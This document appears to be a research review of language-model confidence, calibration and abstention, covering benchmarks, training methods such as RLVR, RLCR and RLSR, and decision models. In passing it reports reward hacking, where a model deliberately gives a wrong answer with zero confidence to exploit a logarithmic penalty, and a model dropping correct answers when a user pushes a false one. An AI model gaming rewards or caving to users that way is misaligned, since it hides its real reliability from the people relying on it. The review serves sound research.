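*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen confidence scores that need no training. One check used Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from 2024, and 500 items from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The AUROCs were 0.780 for agreement among 20 samples, 0.760 for semantic entropy, 0.757 for perplexity, 0.701 for P(True) and 0.640 for stated confidence. Asking for the stated confidence in a separate call raised its AUROC to 0.674.

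If about half the answers were right, each of these AUROCs has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The order of the top three is therefore uncertain, but stated confidence was clearly worse than agreement.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found the reverse with two newer models. On 99 trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, while agreement with three further samples had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, respectively. A version of P(True) in which the model writes a number in a second call had AUROCs of 0.920 and 0.959. Stated confidence was also well calibrated, with an ECE below 0.05 for both models.

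Consistent errors explain much of the poor result for agreement. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer. Such an error can at best tie with a right answer, and a tie counts half, so AUROC could not exceed

$$1-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac49\approx 0.78.$$

The measured value of 0.765 is close to that limit.

These AUROCs are rough estimates because one model made only nine errors and the other eight. They also depend on careful marking. Automatic matching had counted 14 of DeepSeek's first 100 answers as wrong, but on inspection four were right and one question had a disputed answer. A right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence, and when a model makes few real errors, a few such mistakes can distort the result.

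The choice of questions cannot explain all of the difference between old and new models. On the same trivia dataset, *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.564 for the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model.

There is less evidence on longer texts. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write 100 biographical claims, each with its own confidence score. Reference articles supported 83 and contradicted five. Average confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones, so a threshold of 0.8 might still let many false claims through. One of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 0.9.

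### When several answers are right

When a question has several right answers, such as naming a prime below 10, a model that has learned them gives varied answers, so its answers agree less often. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions on awards, political offices, regions, numbers, rivers and languages. Each question asks for one example and has one, two, four or six right answers. The wording stays almost the same, and details such as the range of years change the number of right answers. For example, "Name one person who received" a given award between two dates has more right answers if the dates are further apart.

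Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one right answer to 61.7% on those with six, but every confidence score in the table below fell. The last two columns give the AUROC on questions with one right answer and on a mixture of all four kinds of question.

| Score | Mean confidence, one right answer | Mean confidence, six right answers | AUROC, one right answer | AUROC, mixture |
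|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Semantic entropy, converted to a confidence | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.789 | 0.725 |
| Perplexity, converted to a confidence | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.809 | 0.738 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.729 | 0.667 |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.584 | 0.558 |

Confidence measured by perplexity also falls, even though it is calculated from a single answer, because the model divides its probability among several right answers from the first token onwards. Between questions with one right answer and questions with six, agreement fell by 0.154 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 0.056 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The paper attributes the bigger drop to the larger model's wider knowledge, which gives it more right answers to choose from.

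P(True) should be less affected, since the second prompt is about one answer and the others are irrelevant. Its average fell only slightly, but for this model its AUROC fell by more than that of agreement. With Qwen2.5-32B, P(True) held up as expected, with an AUROC of 0.790 on questions with one right answer and 0.770 on the mixture, where agreement had 0.713.

As a repair, Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of all the sampled replies, whatever they mean:

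$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{20}p(s_i\mid x).$$

They also tried grouping the replies by meaning and dropping the improbable groups, but this made almost no difference. The sum can be greater than 1, so it is not a probability. A reply with probability $p$ appears about $20p$ times in twenty samples and adds $p$ each time, so it contributes $20p^2$ on average. A model that always gives the same string scores 20, and one that is equally likely to give any of twenty strings scores 1.

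The sum therefore distinguishes a few probable answers from many improbable ones, but it still gives a low score when a model splits its probability among several right answers. If a model names each of the four primes below 10 with probability 0.25, the expected score is 5.0, a quarter of the maximum. The question about Australia's capital, with the five replies and probabilities given earlier, scores 5.1, although "Sydney" and "Melbourne" are wrong. Semantic entropy makes the Australian question look much safer than the prime-number question. The sum improves on this by scoring them almost equally, but it still doesn't favour the prime-number question, where every answer is right.

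The measured gain was also modest. On the mixture of MACE questions, the sum had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement. On Natural Questions, the sum did worse than agreement, with 0.756 compared with 0.780. The sum also needs token probabilities and gives every answer to a question the same score.

### How the procedure changes the score

Any confidence score from a language model depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this dependence by holding the answer fixed. On each of four datasets, they asked each of five open models for an answer and a probability that it was right. They then computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities twice, once after the prompt that had produced the answer and once after the bare question.

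The average token score for the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. If an operator chose a threshold of 0.6 using the original prompt and then scored the answers after the bare question, they would defer at least three quarters of them, regardless of their quality.

Rescaling cannot fix this, because the order of the answers also changed. The token score had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Stated confidence, which was the same in both cases, had 0.702, so it was better than the token score only when the bare question was used. In 8 of the 20 settings, the choice of prompt changed which score was better by more than chance could explain.

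Most of the difference came from the instructions in the prompt. An instruction to give only a short guess, with no request for a probability, erased the advantage of stated confidence. A plausible reason is that without such an instruction, a chat model tends to answer in a full sentence, which makes any short answer improbable whether or not it is right.

Stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and either reworded the confidence question or asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. These changes moved the confidence score across a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers. At that rate, a clinic that processed 1,000 letters would handle 40 to 90 of them differently after such a change of prompt.

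The form of an answer also affects the confidence a model states. Kim and Kang inserted answers into the models' replies and let the models write only the probability. Stated confidence was on average 0.114 higher for the standard form of a correct answer than for a listed alternative form. It was on average only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of these pairs it was lower. On questions a model had answered incorrectly, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer.

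These results show that stated confidence from such models is a poor check on another system's answers. Token scores have a similar problem, because the answer a prompt produced scores higher after that prompt than another answer from the same model. Kim and Kang advise setting the threshold with the same prompt and answer source that the system will use in practice.

### When the user disagrees

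In a conversation, what the user says can also change the scores. Tran had Qwen2.5-7B answer trivia questions, then told it that its answer was wrong and suggested a plausible but false alternative. Accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. For the 195 questions with usable data, the AUROCs before and after the user's message were:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
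| Sequence likelihood | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

Before the message, stated confidence was close to useless and the other three scores were about equally good. Afterwards, stated confidence was better than sequence likelihood and the probe. Sequence likelihood probably did worse because the model assigns a high likelihood to repeating text already in the conversation, whether it is true or false. P(True) kept its ranking because it fell sharply, by 0.85 on average, when the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

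Tran trained the probe on the first answers and then left it unchanged. Its score seemed to track how committed the model was to an answer more than whether the answer was correct. When the user just asked the question again, the score rose by 0.38 on average for answers that stayed wrong. On questions the probe had not seen in training, the rise persisted for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, but not reliably for the other models. The table likewise describes one small model.

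Ranking improved, but calibration did not. Qwen2.5-7B's average stated confidence was 0.28 before the message and 0.10 after it, about 0.3 below its accuracy both times. An operator who applied Chow's rule to these numbers would have deferred almost everything.

Tran also told the model, after asking each question twice, to reply "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident. It abstained on 94% of the 81 questions it had got wrong both times, but also on 62% of the 114 it had got right both times. This left about 5 wrong answers and 43 right ones. Selective risk fell from 42% to about 10%, while coverage fell to about 25%. Such an instruction has no adjustable threshold, so the operator cannot easily trade some accuracy for more coverage.

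### Which score suits which access

In their survey, Liu and colleagues group sequence likelihood, P(True) and probes together as methods that need access to the model's internals. In practice, some services give partial access, returning token probabilities but keeping the weights private.

| Access | Score | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Stated confidence | A few tokens, or one short call |
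| Text only | Agreement | Several more replies and a comparison of their meanings |
| Token probabilities | Sequence likelihood | None |
| Token probabilities | P(True) | One short call |
| Weights | Probe | Almost none, after training on marked answers |

When an operator can see only the model's text, stated confidence is the natural score to try first on a recent model, since it takes little compute and did very well in a small test by Meyer and colleagues. For an older open model such as Llama-3.1-70B, agreement is the safer choice. Averaging the two scores raised AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek Flash but lowered it from 0.937 to 0.926 for Claude Sonnet 5, and neither change was statistically reliable. An operator can also ask the true-or-false question many times and count the replies of "true". On Natural Questions, Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.651 this way, compared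 with 0.701 for the token probability.

If token probabilities are available, sequence likelihood needs no extra model call and works well for short answers, provided the operator computes it conditional on the prompt that produced the answer. P(True) is worth an extra call where users may argue with the system, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one model. For long answers, tests by Stacey and colleagues support using a probe, because sequence likelihood ranked these answers no better than chance. A probe requires access to the model's weights, marked answers from the operator's own cases, and new marked answers whenever the kind of case changes.

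## What training does to confidence

Each stage of a language model's training affects how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token across a large body of text. Developers then train the base model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Base models are well calibrated on short free-form answers, but much of the later training makes models overconfident.

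*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on base models. It estimates semantic confidence by sampling, and calls a model semantically calibrated if that confidence matches how often the model's most common answer is right.

### Why pretraining can produce calibration

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the real text. This loss is computed on exact strings, so it is surprising that it produces calibration over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that training removes miscalibration wherever the correction is easy to learn, because miscalibration raises the loss.

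Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every string in its top class by 0.64, and rescaling so that all probabilities add up to one, lowers the confidence to 0.6. The relative probabilities of the wordings within the class stay the same, so only the part of the loss that depends on the class changes. Its average per question falls from

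$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696\quad\text{to}\quad -0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.673.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment of its confidence levels can reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement.

But the adjustment may be hard to learn, because a model writes one token at a time. The replies "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" start with different tokens. To make the whole class less likely, the model has to change the probability of each opening according to how often it leads to Canberra. If $g$ is the probability that a reply will end up in the top class once a given token has been added, and $k$ is the multiplier for that class (0.64 above), then

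$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{token})\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}(\text{token})\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\,g\bigr].$$

The correction is therefore simple if the model can easily compute $g$, including at the start of the reply. This leads to the paper's main condition, that a base model should be semantically calibrated on a kind of question if it can predict, before writing anything, how its own answers will be distributed over meaning classes. It doesn't need to identify the correct class. Such a prediction is plausible for the capital of Australia but not for a long calculation, because the model can't predict the result before working it out.

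Checking the condition doesn't require an answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to output each model's own answer distribution directly from a school mathematics question. Where this prediction was more accurate, the original model was also better calibrated.

The equivalence between calibration and loss is proven, but the theory also assumes that pretraining finds every easy improvement, which has only partial mathematical support. The theory covers only questions that resemble the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

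### Instruction tuning and chain of thought

The experiments covered models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. The four datasets covered trivia (TriviaQA), hard factual questions (SimpleQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2). Each prompt contained five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning before the answer). There were more than 650 evaluations, with 50 samples per question.

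Nearly all the base models, even those with less than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small base model gets more questions wrong, but its answers to each question also vary correspondingly more.

Instruction-trained models were often miscalibrated in all three styles, usually through overconfidence. A family of models built from the base model Mistral-7B helps separate the causes. Its developers first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers with the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the replies that people or other models preferred. The model was fairly well calibrated before and after supervised fine-tuning, but its calibration was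 much worse after DPO.

Chain of thought disturbed calibration even in base models, but in the opposite direction, making them underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common of a base model's 50 answers was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave that answer. An operator with a threshold of 0.9 on semantic confidence would therefore defer many problems that the model had solved. When the same models had to answer the questions immediately, they were less accurate but well calibrated.

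If a base model is calibrated, an operator could apply Chow's rule directly to its semantic confidence. But most services offer models that have been trained further, and these can be badly overconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was on SimpleQA.

### Why a reward for correctness encourages guessing

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that a pretrained model will inevitably make errors on facts that lack repeated support in its training data, such as one-off details, even if the data contain no mistakes. Later training affects whether the model guesses at these facts or abstains.

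Many current models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so the model earns more on average by guessing than by abstaining, as a student does on a test with no penalty for wrong answers.

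The same reward also pushes a model to give one answer every time. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, with a 60% chance that the first is right and a 40% chance that the second is. If it gives the first with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q=1$. The cross-entropy loss for the same case is lowest at $q=0.6$. Pretraining therefore favours a semantic confidence of 0.6, which is calibrated, while RLVR favours a confidence of 1 for an answer that is right 60% of the time.

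*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence during training with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the scores differed very little and a threshold could not easily separate answers.

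A comparison with supervised fine-tuning comes from Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 500 examples of either commonsense questions or content moderation, and tested them on one familiar and one unfamiliar dataset for each task. All the questions had listed options, and confidence was the probability of the token naming the chosen option. Averaged over the three models and four datasets, the results were:

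| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| GRPO | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| GRPO with a calibration term | 86.3% | 0.085 |

GRPO gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning but much worse calibration. Models trained with GRPO had a lower ECE than the original models mainly because they made fewer errors. A model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, and after GRPO the ECE (0.133) was almost the same as the error rate (0.140).

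The original models already had this overconfidence before GRPO. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 replies per question from them, 94.6% to 99.9% of the replies gave the chosen option a probability above 0.99. RLVR can only make some of a model's existing kinds of reply more common, and these models produced almost no cautious replies to reinforce.

The cause seems to be the reasoning before the answer. Yaldiz and colleagues took questions on which a model was nearly certain and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases and was again nearly certain. The final token's probability thus measured how clearly the preceding text pointed to an option, and had little to do with whether it was right.

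The GRPO models in the table reasoned before answering and the fine-tuned models did not, so some of the difference in calibration may come from the reasoning rather than the training method. The calibration term in the last row acts directly on the final token. When an answer is wrong, it pushes that token's probabilities towards an even split among the options, and when the answer is right, it keeps the probability of the chosen option high.

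Training can also affect how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, which ECE does not measure. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning raised the average AUROC of Qwen3-4B's confidence from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut its calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made its confidence less reliable. The paper proposes another round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, using the model's own outputs.

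### RLCR: a reward for honest confidence

Developers can also change the reward itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Mehul Damani, Isha Puri and colleagues at MIT, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, RLCR. The model writes an answer and a stated confidence $s$ between 0 and 1. With $c=1$ for a right answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R_{\text{RLCR}}=c-(s-c)^2.$$

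The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

$$p^2-(s-p)^2.$$

The second part is zero only if the model states its true chance of being right. The first part grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It cannot gain by deliberately giving a bad answer and reporting low confidence in it.

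Other penalties can create that loophole. A logarithmic penalty also gives any given answer its highest expected score when the model reports its true confidence, but the penalty is so large on uncertain questions that a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than an honest attempt. At $p=0.3$, an honest attempt scores about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores exactly 0. The honest attempt has the higher expected score only when $p$ is above about 0.65.

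*Beyond Binary Rewards* demonstrates the problem on a toy task in which a model has to name one of several numbered arms. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to name an arm that did not exist with a confidence of 0, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. With the Brier penalty, accuracy was 34.4% and ECE was 0.02. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives more general conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

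RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90% without reducing accuracy in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, according to MIT EECS's summary, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*. The tests included six datasets not used in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse than in the original model.

### RLSR: a reward for the right order

An operator who sets a confidence threshold needs right answers to rank above wrong ones in confidence, and RLCR rewards this only indirectly. Luo and colleagues therefore designed reinforcement learning for selection reward (RLSR) to improve the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

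A wrong answer counts towards AURC at its own rank and at every rank below it, so its total weight depends on its rank. Among $N$ answers, if $r$ is the rank counted from the least confident one, the weight is

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{N-r+1}+\frac{1}{N-r+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{N},\qquad \text{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{\text{wrong answers}}\alpha.$$

With ten answers, the most confident has a weight of 2.93 and the least confident 0.10. In the earlier example, the errors at ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10 from the top have weights of 1.10, 0.48, 0.21 and 0.10. These add up to 1.89, and dividing by ten gives the same AURC as before, 0.189.

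Using AURC as the reward would penalise wrong answers but give nothing for right ones. RLSR instead gives $+\alpha$ for a right answer and $-\alpha$ for a wrong one. Ranking every answer in the training data after each update would take too long, so Luo and colleagues rank the answers within a batch of 1,536 (32 attempts at each of 48 questions).

The expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is $(2p-1)\alpha$. Over a batch, the total is highest when the answers are ranked by $p$, which is the best order for selective prediction. But a higher rank increases a single answer's expected reward whenever $p$ is above 0.5, so the reward encourages the model to overstate its confidence in any answer that is more likely right than wrong. RLSR should therefore improve ranking more than calibration.

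The results fit this. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and tested it on versions of that dataset and on six others:

| Training | AURC, HotPotQA | ECE, HotPotQA | Accuracy on the most confident 10%, HotPotQA | AURC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 0.44 |
| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 |
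| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.46 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.41 |

RLCR had by far the best calibration, and RLSR the best ranking. On HotPotQA questions that the three trained models all got right or all got wrong, RLCR's average confidence was 0.45 for right answers and 0.39 for wrong ones. These scores reflect that the model is often wrong, but they hardly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. RLSR's averages were 0.89 and 0.52. On the other datasets, both RLVR and RLCR had a worse AURC than the original model. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, RLSR's lead over RLCR was only 0.02 on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

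They also tested the HotPotQA models on medical exam questions, where overall accuracy was 57% to 59%. For each method, they looked for a confidence threshold that gave at least 75% accuracy on one half of the questions, then applied it to the other half. RLVR had no such threshold, because only 66.6% of its full-confidence answers were right. RLCR's threshold gave 72.2% accuracy at 1.4% coverage, and RLSR's gave 78.9% at 3.0%.

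These percentages come from very few answers. Of 1,273 test questions, RLCR answered about 18 and got 13 right, so one more right answer would have met the target. RLSR answered about 38 and got 30 right. Its threshold was already at the maximum of 1.0, so an operator could not have raised it to reduce errors.

Luo and colleagues trained on free-form answers, but their method needs a program or model that can mark each answer right or wrong. This is feasible for short facts and mathematics. They leave open-ended writing and longer conversations to future work.

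### Learning to abstain or setting a threshold

Developers can train a model to write "I don't know" instead of training it to produce a better confidence score. TruthRL, one such method, gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such training works better than leaving the model unchanged and setting a threshold on a confidence score, in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*.

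A fair comparison requires equal coverage, since a model can lower its error rate simply by answering less. Zhang and colleagues measured how many questions each abstaining model answered and set the threshold on the other system to answer the same number. They then split the difference in selective risk into two parts. At coverage $c$, with an original error rate of $r_0$,

$$\text{risk}=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

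$G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of errors the training corrected minus the number it introduced, divided by the number of questions answered.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and after training it answers only 70. If 24 of the 30 withheld questions would have been errors, 16 errors remain among the 70 answers, a risk of 22.9%. If training has also corrected five of those wrong answers, 11 errors remain and the risk is 15.7%. A confidence threshold on the original model can achieve the first reduction but not the second.

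The study used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of short factual questions. On average, the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on the original model's semantic entropy, but only 59.5% for a threshold on its average log-probability. TruthRL's advantage over semantic entropy therefore came from answering better (a net gain of about 5 percentage points) rather than from choosing better when to abstain.

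This suggested training the model only for accuracy and setting a threshold afterwards. The table gives the average selective risk for three kinds of abstention training and for two alternatives at the same coverage. R-Tuning uses supervised fine-tuning on examples that include "I don't know", and UCPO uses reinforcement learning with an abstention reward that changes during training.

| Abstention training | Its risk | Original model, threshold on semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, threshold on a probe |
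|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

A threshold on the untrained model did better than R-Tuning and UCPO. TruthRL did better than the threshold, and accuracy training followed by a probe did slightly better than TruthRL. That last advantage came from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL had the lower risk, by an average of 0.3 percentage points.

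Training a model for accuracy can make the confidence scores used for thresholding less reliable. In Llama-3.1-8B, it often substantially reduced the AUROC of log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy. The probe was less affected because Zhang and colleagues retrained it on the new model's hidden states. Operators should therefore retrain the probe when they update a model, even if the questions stay the same.

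A threshold also gives the operator more control than changing the reward for abstaining. In principle, a model that gets +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $a$ for abstaining should answer if its probability of being right, $p$, is at least $(1+a)/2$. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should thus give thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. But retraining TruthRL with each of these rewards changed coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, the model answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher, though it should have answered fewer.

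### Stating the rewards in a prompt

An operator who cannot retrain a model can instead describe a reward scheme in the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that gives +1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also has the model state its confidence, and it lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. A model that maximized its expected score would answer only when its chance of being right was at least 70%.

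To find out what each abstention prevented, the researchers then made the model give its best guess at every question it had declined. This also let them compare the prompt with a plain threshold on stated confidence at the same coverage. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly little-known subjects, the share of wrong answers among those released was:

| Model | Coverage | I-CALM | Threshold on stated confidence |
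|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

Zong and colleagues report that the prompt improved the quality of abstention, measured as the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, by an average of 28.7%. Most of that average comes from the small Llama model, which improved by 78%. The prompt made little difference to Gemini and did worse than the threshold on GPT-5 mini, whose score fell by 8%.

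Telling a model only that it may say "I don't know" had less predictable effects. Llama answered just 0.2% of the questions, and GPT-5 mini answered 29%. I-CALM avoided such low coverage partly because it included a request for the model's confidence. Without that request, GPT-5 mini's coverage under I-CALM fell from 56% to 25%.

The models did not use the stated rewards to calculate when to answer. In a version without the five principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have raised GPT-5 mini's confidence threshold from 0.7 to about 0.994. Yet 42.5% of its released answers were wrong, compared with 41.8% before. A reward of 40 for abstaining should have stopped it from answering, since a right answer earned only 1. The error rate fell to 28.5%, but the model still released about two thirds of the answers it would have got right. An operator can use such a prompt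 to make a model more cautious, but cannot calculate the error rate from the prompt's rewards and penalties.

### How often released models guess

Leading commercial models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which models may decline to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October page, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

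This rate is not the selective risk, because it leaves out the right answers. If a model answers a share $a$ of all questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of $h$, then

$$\text{coverage}=a+h(1-a),\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{h(1-a)}{a+h(1-a)}.$$

With a rate of 59%, a model that got 60% of all questions right would have a selective risk of 28%, and one that got 30% right would have a risk of 58%. A model with a rate of only 4% can still give very unreliable answers. If it declined almost everything and got only 1% of the questions right, it would answer about 5% of them, and 80% of those answers would be wrong. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy on the test was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2, so Astra's high rate applies to a relatively small pool of missed questions.

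Accuracy and the hallucination rate together would give one point on the risk-coverage plot, not a curve. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, but we can't tell from these figures. Drawing the curve would require a confidence score for every answer, plus a forced best guess and its score for every question the model declined.

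## Selective prediction when the options are listed

Listing the options keeps a model from spreading its probability over many wordings of the same answer and makes its answers easy to mark. But the confidence score can still be misleading, because it depends on the number of options, their names and whether any of them fits the case.

### Reading a distribution over the options

To read option probabilities from an ordinary language model, software takes the model's probabilities for the option letters and rescales them to sum to one. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) did this with two open models. The prompts gave each option a single-token code and ended with an instruction to reply with only the code.

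If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.05, rescaling the three to sum to 1 gives 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. Raw probabilities of 0.006, 0.0025 and 0.001 would give the same values, even though the model would almost certainly have produced a different token. The options' total probability is therefore worth checking before rescaling. In tests by Deußer and colleagues, the median total was 0.997 for Qwen3.8-27B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-E4B, so rescaling changed little.

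An operator can also ask the model to write out a probability for each option, but then software has to parse the reply. Rafe and Das (2026) tried both methods in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, using requests with 150 possible intents. In 160 of 600 replies, Qwen3.6-27B copied an option's description along with its code, and the strict parser rejected those replies. The model's accuracy was 68.3% with the strict parser, 90.7% when the parser accepted such replies, and 91.2% when the researchers read the option probabilities directly.

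### Typed decision models

A typed decision model returns a probability for each option listed in the request and writes no text. The first was Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in early access on 15 September 2026. TypeSafe calls it a "System One model", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking.

A request to Jev contains a state, such as a customer's message, and one or more questions about it. A Choice question has up to 255 options, each of which can have a description. The answer to a Score question is a position on an ordered scale, and the answer to a Noul question is the probability that a statement is true. Jev accepts a new list of options with every request, unlike conventional classifiers, which learn a fixed set of categories in training.

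TypeSafe trains Jev with a method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the goal is for answers assigned a probability of 80% to be right about 80% of the time. The company has not published Jev's architecture, training data or reward.

Other developers soon released open models with the same interface. One of them, decider-2b, uses the scores of option letters, much as Deußer and colleagues did with ordinary models. Laya instead places a marker token beside each option and scores the markers.

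Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, audited 28 papers posted between 19 and 24 September 2026 and found no independent accuracy advantage for the new interface. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, only five clearly compared it with option probabilities from an ordinary language model or from the same underlying model. In a test on detecting scam calls, the typed version had an AUROC of 0.974 and an ordinary fine-tuned model had 0.950, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a test on images, a dedicated decision component and the ordinary readout both had an average accuracy of 76.1%.

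Training a model to make decisions improves its accuracy. Rafe and Das compared Kev-9B, an open decision model, with the language model its developer started from, reading option probabilities from both. Kev-9B was more accurate by 14.9 percentage points on workflow decisions and 12.2 points on intents. This gain does not depend on the typed interface, because a developer could give an ordinary language model similar training and read its option letters.

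Tang and Zheng found that Jev's clearest advantages were speed and cost. In Rafe and Das's tests, Jev typically took 138 milliseconds per workflow request and cost $0.0079 per thousand decisions. Reading option probabilities from Gemma-4-31B, a larger open language model, cost about $0.022 per thousand decisions.

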